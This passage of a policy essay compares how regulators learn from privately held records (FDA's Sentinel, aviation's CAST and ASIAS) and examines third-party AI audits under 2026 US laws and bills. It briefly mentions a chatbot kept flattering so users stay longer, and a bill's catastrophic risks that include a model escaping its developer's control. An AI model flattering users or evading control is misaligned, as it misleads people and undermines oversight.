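Even a complete public register of AI trials would leave the underlying records with the companies. Private firms also hold most of the records of who took which drug and how each flight went, but US drug and airline regulators now learn from those records without holding them.

### Sentinel, the network for medicines

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Trials of that size can miss a rare side effect or a small rise in a common illness. About 20 million Americans had taken the painkiller Vioxx by 2004, when its maker, Merck, withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA had relied mainly on doctors and patients to report side effects, but a doctor treating a 65-year-old for a heart attack has little reason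 to suspect a painkiller.

In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (*110th Congress Public Law 85*), the US Congress required the FDA to build a system that searches health records for drug risks. The system had to cover at least 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012, without disclosing information that identifies anyone. The FDA announced in 2016 that the system, called Sentinel, was fully operational.

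1. Insurers and health systems, known as data partners, convert their own records into a common format, so that a prescription or a diagnosis looks the same in every partner's files.
2. The FDA designs a study, and a coordinating centre writes one program to carry it out.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own computers.
4. The partners send back summary results with identities removed, and the centre combines them into a report for the FDA.

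The FDA has no direct access to the partners' records, so there is no central file that a hacker could steal. In October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative counted 138.7 million people, about two in five Americans, who had both medical and drug coverage and whose records were still growing.

By law, the FDA can order a drug maker to run a safety study after approval only if it decides that side-effect reports and Sentinel cannot answer the question. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) lists 86 studies from 2022 to 2024. They contributed to one product withdrawal and four changes to drug labels, and in 17 studies the FDA decided that it didn't need to act. The FDA publishes the results, along with the code for studies that compare risks, so anyone with other health data can repeat those analyses.

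#### Weight-loss drugs and self-harm

One Sentinel study addressed a question much like the one about teenagers. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Wegovy. FDA (2026) describes a comparison of 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes, using records from 10 data partners. About 1.16 million had started a GLP-1 drug, and 1.08 million had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. Everyone in the comparison therefore had diabetes and had just started a new treatment for it. People who take no medicine would have made a poor comparison group because they differ from patients in too many ways.

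Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 people a year on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors, after adjustment for other differences. The risk on GLP-1 drugs was 0.93 times the risk on SGLT2 inhibitors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a 19% lower risk to an 8% higher one.

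These rates are close to the invented ones in the teenager example, but the interval is wider than one might expect with 2.2 million people. By a rough calculation, about 370 cases in each group would produce an interval that wide. Either the researchers followed most people for only a few months, or the adjustment left many people out. The study could have missed a harm that takes years to develop.

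This comparison covered people with diabetes, but the warnings under review were on drugs approved for weight loss. For people with obesity and no diabetes, the FDA only described how often self-harm occurred. The agency therefore also relied on 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, which showed no increased risk. On 13 January 2026, two and a half years after the investigation began, the FDA asked the makers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warning.

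#### What Sentinel cannot see

The FDA records the safety concerns that Sentinel's main system cannot assess, which is useful to anyone planning a similar system. It recorded 134 from 2022 to 2024. The table gives the reasons, excluding concerns about pregnancy. A concern can have several reasons.

| What Sentinel lacked | Safety concerns affected |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results and other structured clinical data | 60 |
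| Diagnosis codes that identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| A tested method of finding the condition from codes | 25 |
| Details that appear only in doctors' notes | 25 |
| Enough years of records for each person, mainly to study cancer | 25 |
| A link to another source, such as causes of death | 21 |
| Records of non-prescription medicines | 9 |
| Enough people | 3 |

Most of these gaps exist because insurers collect records to pay bills. A bill records a blood test but not its result. People without insurance are missing from the data. Adding more people would solve very few of these problems.

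#### A plan to centralise the data

The FDA now intends to abandon the distributed design. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of an FDA meeting with drug makers, whose fees help pay for Sentinel, describes a "Sentinel 3.0" that would keep all the data on one platform, where FDA staff could analyse them directly. *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), an FDA notice that only asked companies for information, adds that a single commercial data broker might acquire and license the records. In the meantime, a temporary contract with Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, an insurer, keeps the present system running, according to Govly.

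A central platform should make complicated studies faster and bring in more laboratory results. But it would also create the single store of records that Sentinel has avoided, and the FDA would depend on a broker's account of where the data came from. The FDA and the drug makers had not agreed on the funding when they met in December 2025.

### How airlines came to share their mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

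Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers and removed the names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the scheme but does not collect the reports itself, because pilots were unlikely to report mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents do not qualify.

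#### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

After two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, the White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Airlines and manufacturers had already formed a safety group, and the FAA had its own programme. The two merged into the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which a government official and an industry representative lead jointly. Its members include airlines, aircraft and engine makers, unions, the FAA and NASA.

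*Safer Skies*, an article from ALPA, the main US pilots' union, describes joint teams that divide the work. An analysis team studies the records of one type of accident, such as those in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, and lists what might have prevented each one. An implementation team then works out which measures are practical and affordable. Members choose the final list by consensus and commit to carrying it out. One early measure was equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

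The FAA can pressure airlines that ignore this work. According to the agency's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may inspect an airline more often if it hasn't.

#### ASIAS and protection for those who report

Once crashes became rare, there were too few to learn from. In 2007 the FAA and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the Flight Safety Foundation describes as an outgrowth of CAST's methods. It looks for warning signs in ordinary flights. Airlines contribute aircraft recordings of speed, height and other measurements, and reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the combined data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare its rate of badly judged landings,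 for example, with the average for all airlines, but cannot look up a rival's.

By 2016, 45 airlines, 20 corporate operators, two manufacturers and two maintenance companies were taking part, according to the US road safety agency (NHTSA, 2016). The data came from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

Airlines and unions would not have agreed to this without protection from punishment. When a pilot reports a mistake through an airline's scheme, a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA decides together what to do. The usual result is retraining or a change in procedure. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate disregard for safety. FAA rules bar the agency from using the flight recordings to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Federal law also shields the shared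 data from public records requests.

The secrecy has a cost, since independent researchers cannot check what ASIAS finds or notice what it overlooks.

| Decision | Sentinel | CAST and ASIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The FDA, with advice from outside committees | Boards that government and industry share |
| Money | The FDA, partly from drug makers' fees | The FAA pays for ASIAS; members pay their own staff |
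| Data | Insurers and health systems | Airlines, with MITRE holding the combined data |
| Method | The FDA and the coordinating centre | Joint teams and MITRE's analysts |
| Review | The FDA, though outsiders can examine the results and much of the code | The same shared boards |
| Publication | The FDA publishes the results | CAST publishes its safety measures; the ASIAS data stay private |
| Action | The FDA can seek label changes or order studies | Airlines volunteer, and FAA inspectors follow up |

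#### How much of the improvement was due to CAST?

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. This isn't directly comparable with the 80% target, which was for the rate of fatal accidents, because fatality risk also depends on how many of the people on board die. Hardly anyone died on US airlines in 1998, so the figure for that year must be an average over a longer period. If that period included 1996, one of the worst years in decades, some improvement was likely whatever anyone did.

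*Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, a summary that draws on an FAA fact sheet, credits the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". These causes overlap. For example, CAST promoted ground-warning equipment that the FAA also made compulsory.

Flying was becoming safer everywhere, and that trend gives a rough idea of CAST's share of the 83% fall in US risk. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has found that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight has roughly halved every ten years since the late 1960s. If the US risk was 100 in 1998 and had followed that trend without CAST, it would have fallen to 50 by 2008. It actually fell to 17, so at most 33 of the 83 points, or about two-fifths, would be due to CAST, and that amount also includes any effect of luck and other American changes. This estimate may be too low,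 because foreign airlines adopted some of CAST's measures and so the worldwide trend already includes part of its effect. Nobody can give a precise share, but crediting CAST with all of the 83% is hard to defend.

CAST next aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had this data but had not closed the helicopter route.

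### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA let Boeing carry out much of the 737 MAX's safety assessment itself. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, and manufacturers' engineers often know the design better, so US law has long allowed it to delegate some of the work. From 2009, a unit of employees paid and managed by Boeing approved parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to this unit, and 79 of 91 by late 2016.

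Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. The original version worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail surface about four times as far, and had it rely on one sensor. Key FAA engineers did not receive a full account of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training.

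In October 2018 and March 2019 the sensor sent false readings on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Delegation was only part of the failure. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the planes only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. ASIAS would probably not have helped, because it collects data mainly from US operators and both crashes involved foreign airlines.

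Boeing's employees may not have felt able to report everything they saw. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

The MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it is triggered, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. A December 2020 law made wider changes to the approval system.

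- The FAA must approve the people a manufacturer chooses for its delegated unit.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and face penalties if they hide them.
- Managers who put pressure on the unit can also face penalties.
- The FAA must itself review critical design features, including assumptions about how quickly pilots will react, before it delegates work on them.

In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress ordered found that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for managers to retaliate against its members. The EU's Code of Practice also relies on companies to make the first judgement of many risks, so safety staff at AI companies could face similar pressure.

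### Would these methods work for AI?

Sentinel can study a drug because one insurer usually has both the pharmacy bill and the hospital bill for the same person. No organisation has both chatbot records and medical records for the same person. Insurers have no record of a teenager's chatbot use. They also have no record of aspirin bought with cash, which is why the FDA includes non-prescription medicines in its list of gaps. Copying Sentinel's design would therefore not be enough to answer the self-harm question.

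A smaller version, in which every AI company ran the same program on its own logs and returned only totals, could still let outsiders compare rates of harmful conversations across companies.

AI in medical devices is the closest match to Sentinel, since hospitals should have records of both the device's use and the patient's health. ECRI, a US health care safety non-profit, announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026).

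#### Harms that nobody counts

Hospitals have codes for self-harm, so researchers can count cases among chatbot users once they know who those users are. But they have no code for a student who can no longer plan an essay alone, or for a person who cannot get through an evening without talking to a chatbot. These harms could affect far more people than self-harm does and still not appear in health records.

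Researchers can measure a lost skill if someone recorded it beforehand. Four Polish clinics had tracked how often their doctors found growths during colonoscopies, and in 2025 researchers compared the figures from before and after the clinics introduced AI assistance. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth had dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. Changes in patients or workload might explain some of the drop, but nobody would have known about it without the earlier figures. School test results could serve the same purpose, but most office work has no comparable records.

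#### Rivals and lawsuits

Airlines benefit from each other's safety because a crash frightens passengers away from the whole industry, and any airline might make the same mistake. AI companies, by contrast, compete by advertising their safety results, and their usage records reveal what customers want. They also face lawsuits over deaths, and shared records of failures could become evidence against them. Sentinel avoids this problem by getting its data from insurers instead of drug makers. Phone makers, app stores and schools hold some records of AI use and might similarly supply data, though they would know much less than AI companies about what people typed.

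Governments would need to be careful if they offered aviation's protections to AI companies. Those protections were designed mainly for people who make honest mistakes, such as a pilot who misreads an instrument and gains nothing from it. A company that keeps a chatbot flattering because users stay longer benefits from the problem. It would be reasonable to protect an engineer who reports the flattery, but not the company if it then does nothing.

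#### Products that change within weeks

The GLP-1 study combined users from October 2015 to September 2023, which made sense because a drug's molecule stays the same. If each version of a chatbot lasted only three months, the self-harm study would need about four times as many people to judge any one version, or roughly 6.6 million in each group. The two groups together would include more than half of all Americans aged 13 to 17. Researchers could combine several versions, but they might then miss a bad one because its results would be averaged with the others.

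Researchers could get answers sooner by counting warning signs instead of disasters, as ASIAS does. Badly judged landings are much more common than crashes, so airlines can see within weeks whether a new procedure has made such landings rarer. For chatbots, researchers could count replies that encourage self-harm, as Mengesha and colleagues tried to do from outside the companies. But nobody has yet shown which kinds of chatbot conversation tend to come before self-harm, whereas aviation investigators have spent decades learning which warning signs tend to come before a crash. A company could therefore reduce these replies without making any teenager safer.

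## Should private assessors do the work under public rules?

AI companies have good reasons not to share their records with rivals, but they might let an inspector read them in confidence. Accountants work this way when they examine a company's books each year and publish only their opinion of them. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on similar inspections of AI companies, and members of Congress proposed several more. Most of the inspectors would be private third-party assessors, organisations that test or audit an AI system but neither develop nor use it. A few years earlier, American hospitals and technology companies had tried a version of this idea but gave it up before their planned network opened.

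### The Coalition for Health AI

Hospitals buy AI tools that predict, for example, which patients will develop heart failure. A tool that works at one hospital may fail at another whose patients are older or poorer. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) wanted to find such failures before hospitals bought the tools. Brian Anderson, a doctor then at MITRE, helped found it in 2021, and it relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, its founding members included the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, whose health systems pledged $1.25 million, as well as Microsoft and Amazon.

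Two federal officials joined CHAI's board as non-voting members: Micky Tripathi, who coordinated national policy on health records, and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA. Both had helped write a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA* in which CHAI's leaders proposed a nationwide network of "assurance laboratories". The Biden administration liked the idea partly because the FDA lacked the staff to examine so many tools itself.

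Anderson wanted about 30 laboratories, spread so that their combined patients would resemble the country's. The laboratories could have shown, for instance, whether a tool worked less well for rural or Black patients, which comes close to measuring a population-level effect. But CHAI planned to let each vendor decide whether a laboratory's results became public. A vendor could have kept a bad result private, so hospitals could not have told a tool that had failed from one that nobody had tested.

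The plan soon met political opposition. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress warned the FDA not to hand its work to an organisation that gave small businesses no place in its governance. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in health start-ups, argued that CHAI would let Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic control which new products reached the market. a16z was accusing CHAI of capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve those it oversees or is paid by. Tripathi and Tazbaz left the board in July.

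CHAI's own members had more basic doubts. When about 80 of them met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they discussed who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for the tests, how poorer hospitals would see the results, and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

He told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term, though CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025. He said the plan failed because hospitals cared more about monitoring tools after buying them than about testing them beforehand. One wealthy hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI now recommends companies that help hospitals with monitoring. The nearest thing to a laboratory is a partnership in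 which two medical schools supply patient data and a company, BeeKeeper AI, uses the data to test heart failure tools.

In October 2025 the deputy health secretary and the head of the FDA wrote that they would not let CHAI act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI. The laboratories had ended months before this attack, so it was not the cause, although CHAI may have realized earlier that it could no longer count on federal support.

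Several decision rights were missing from the plan. Nobody had settled who would pay, vendors controlled publication, and no hospital or regulator had to act on a bad result. Giving officials seats without votes may have been worse than giving them votes or no seats at all, since it made CHAI look like an arm of the government without giving the government control over it.

### How an independent verification organisation would work

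An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a government-licensed third-party assessor. In the basic model that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes, the government sets safety standards, competing private organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer for the checks to gain public trust and some "legal clarity". Fathom, a US non-profit that takes money from philanthropists but not from corporations, spent two years developing this model. The California Senate's analysis of the state's IVO bill, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom as the bill's source.

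The most detailed version is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would require checks for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

1. A new official in the Commerce Department licenses IVOs. Applicants must prove that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods.
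2. Each of the largest developers hires a licensed IVO.
3. The IVO can see the developer's unredacted records and question its staff. If the developer limits this access, the IVO must say so in its report.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold it back.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether that is enough.
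6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions.

An independent verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.

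Under this bill the IVO mostly examines the company, including its safety rules, its monitoring and how it corrects problems. The IVO looks only for catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or escaping its developer's control.

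In the invented self-harm example, chatbot use caused about 165 extra cases among 1.65 million teenagers in a year. That is more than three times the threshold of 50 people. But each case is a separate incident, and none involves a weapon, cyberattack or loss of control, so the IVO would have no duty to look for them.

#### What a company gains in court

The legal benefit to companies is the most disputed part of the model. Under an early version of California's SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified AI model had taken reasonable care, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*. Parents who sued such a developer over a teenager's death would have had to overcome that presumption to win.

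The version that became law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The court can consider the audit alongside all the other evidence, including any that the company ignored the audit's findings. This is much fairer to families, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer for audits. Big customers or insurers might give them more reason by asking for an IVO's report, as banks ask for audited accounts.

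Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless they could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one lawsuit over a cyberattack on a power grid could bankrupt them. But the protection would also reduce the fear of ruin, which is one reason auditors are careful. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports the laws, makes this point with the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, a fraudulent energy company. An IVO that did poor work could still lose its licence.

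### The laws and bills of 2026

| Text | Who assesses | Effects on populations, or only catastrophic risk? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register, some of them designated as IVOs; companies choose whether to use an IVO | Possibly both, because the law does not define "risks" | Law since 9 September; the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs |
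| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor every year; compulsory for large developers | Catastrophic risk | Law since 6 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs that the largest developers must hire | Catastrophic risk only, in the July text | Not law; Trahan has put forward a revised version without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs, with government approval before a model's release | Dangerous frontier models | Not law; Senator Adam Schiff has introduced it |
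| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Mainly dangerous models, though much depends on the standards the government writes | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no licence | Catastrophic risk | Leaked draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three congressional proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER proposal is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

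Politico published Anthropic's bill on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough". A company may sincerely ask for regulation and still prefer assessors that the government has not vetted.

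California's law leaves the most room for studying populations. Its IVOs must show that they can assess "the risks posed by an AI system or model", which could include a chatbot's effect on teenagers or a benefits system's effect on disabled people. Whether such effects are covered will depend on the criteria that the state's Government Operations Agency writes by January 2028. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, which have the strongest interest in a broad reading of "risks", only "as appropriate".

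An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to do this work. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the commission would have written two levels of standard, a minimum based on existing law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the two levels. The companion law, AB 1405, sets up the state register and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has taken a smaller step and asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, so a bill could follow in early 2027.

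The federal government's current arrangement relies on promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, with SpaceX, xAI's owner, now listed in xAI's place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before any government has licensed one or settled what an AI audit should contain.

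### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has tried compulsory private audits of AI that affects large groups of people. A 2021 law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software.

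The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The ratio is the share of a group that the software selects, divided by the share for the group it selects at the highest rate. If it selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York audits do not cover age or disability, and employers do not have to stop using software that has a low ratio.

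For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other 373 employers may have broken the law, but others may not use such software or may use it in a way the law does not cover. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

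Employers have this freedom because they decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover software only if its score replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, so an employer can claim to be exempt by saying that a recruiter always has the final word. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed auditors and other people who work with the law, and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies thought they were exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

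Employers also had little to fear from the city. A first violation costs at most $500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could bring a discrimination lawsuit. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

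Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. There are too few audits to estimate how hiring software affects women or Black applicants in the city.

| Decision | CHAI's planned laboratories | New York City's hiring audits | IVOs in the July FRONTIER Act |
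|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | CHAI and its members | The city, which limits them to bias by sex and race | Congress, which limits them to catastrophic risk |
| Money | Never settled | Employers or software vendors | The developer |
| Data | The hospitals that host the laboratories | Employers and vendors | The developer, but the IVO can see everything it reasonably needs |
| Method | CHAI's standards | City rules | Each IVO, in a plan that the government approves |
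| Review | CHAI, which would certify the laboratories | The city, mainly after complaints | The Commerce Department, which can withdraw a licence |
| Publication | The vendor decides | The employer, if it thinks the law applies | The developer, with redactions; the government can see the whole report |
| Action | Nobody had to act | Nobody has to act | The developer must respond, and the government can suspend a model in an emergency |

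The FRONTIER Act avoids several of New York's mistakes. Whether a developer needs an IVO depends on its revenue and spending, which are much harder to dispute than how far a recruiter relies on a score. Violations could be fined up to $1 million a day.

### When a company pays its own assessor

California's law and the July FRONTIER Act both let the company choose its assessor. California's law allows an IVO to accept "reasonable market rates" from the company but bans fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for its yearly audits, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. Banning such fees stops the crudest form of bribery, but assessors still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again the next year.

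The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of changes to this system, run with the state regulator in 473 factories. In about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

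Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they visited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about violations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show whether random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements mattered most. Emissions are also easier to measure twice than the quality of an AI company's safety procedures. Even so, the trial is the strongest evidence available on this question, and it deals with a problem that affects whole populations.

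The risk grows when companies can shop around for an assessor. Suppose a company has a serious flaw in its safety system, and each of five licensed assessors has a 20% chance of missing it. If the government assigns one assessor at random, the flaw has a 20% chance of being missed. If the company can consult all five and hire the one that seems most satisfied with its system, the chance that at least one would miss the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real assessors would probably often miss the same things, which would make the gap smaller.

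The FRONTIER Act's main defence against lenient IVOs is that an IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified proves unsafe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives assessors a strong reason to write down their doubts. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could work for many years before one exposed it, while a strict IVO might lose its client within months. For common harms, such as bad replies to suicidal users, a regulator could catch a lenient IVO much sooner by checking its judgements against later data.

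Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and the United States has chosen to police it. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Financial auditors make many mistakes even though their century-old profession has agreed standards and a full-time inspector. AI auditing is newer and does not yet have either.

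A government could copy Gujarat's system by collecting a fee from each AI company and assigning the assessors itself. In much the same way, the Health Effects Institute has kept car makers from choosing who studies exhaust. AI companies would object that an assigned assessor might not understand their systems or might also work for a rival, so the government would probably have to let them reject an assessor for a stated reason.

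### The case for private assessors, and the objections

Governments are short of people who can do this work, as CAISI's limited budget and the EU's small evaluation unit show. Private assessors can pay higher salaries, and companies' fees can cover the cost, so the amount of checking can grow with the industry rather than with the public budget.

Supporters also expect private assessors to keep up with the technology. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations that can improve their methods, instead of writing one test into law. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that IVOs make oversight "adaptive in a way static rules never could". The argument is strongest for tests that go out of date in months and weaker for population studies, which need the same measures year after year. If five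 competing IVOs defined a harmful conversation in five ways, researchers could not compare one company with another.

Critics often object that the work cannot yet be done well. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that Illinois has ordered audits from a profession that does not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework would rely on methods nobody has developed. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest but warns that tests often fail to measure what their designers intend.

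The usual reply is that a profession develops once someone has to pay for its services. The FRONTIER Act allows for a slow start by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the government has licensed one that can take new clients. That seems sensible. The White House's 31 December deadline has no such safeguard. A weak audit may be worse than none if the public takes it as proof of safety.

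The pool of qualified people is also small. The FRONTIER Act calls for assessors who know how to make frontier models safe and are independent of the AI industry, but most people with that knowledge have worked for the industry or hope to. The FAA had the same problem when it let Boeing's own employees approve parts of the 737 MAX. An IVO's staff would at least not answer to the managers of the company they assess, and a law could make them wait a year or two before taking a job there.

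The Center for Democracy and Technology's more serious objection is that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and "do more to protect AI companies than people". The proposals in Congress largely do neglect those harms, though their sponsors could fairly answer that a catastrophe may be impossible to undo and that a regulator with limited staff should start with that risk. The concern about protecting companies is weaker than it was, since California dropped the presumption that would have helped them in court.

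#### What an assessor of procedures can miss

The scandal over PIP, a French maker of breast implants, shows why effects on populations need their own evidence. EU law lets private bodies certify medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's procedures from 1997 and announced its visits in advance. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which its staff hid before inspections. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants.

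French surgeons noticed that an unusual number of PIP's breast implants were rupturing, and in 2010 government inspectors visited the company without much warning and found the unapproved silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, said that PIP had deceived it and that the rules required it to check procedures, not to test implants. Both points have some merit. The EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. But information about patients exposed the fraud, and the certifier had no duty to collect it.

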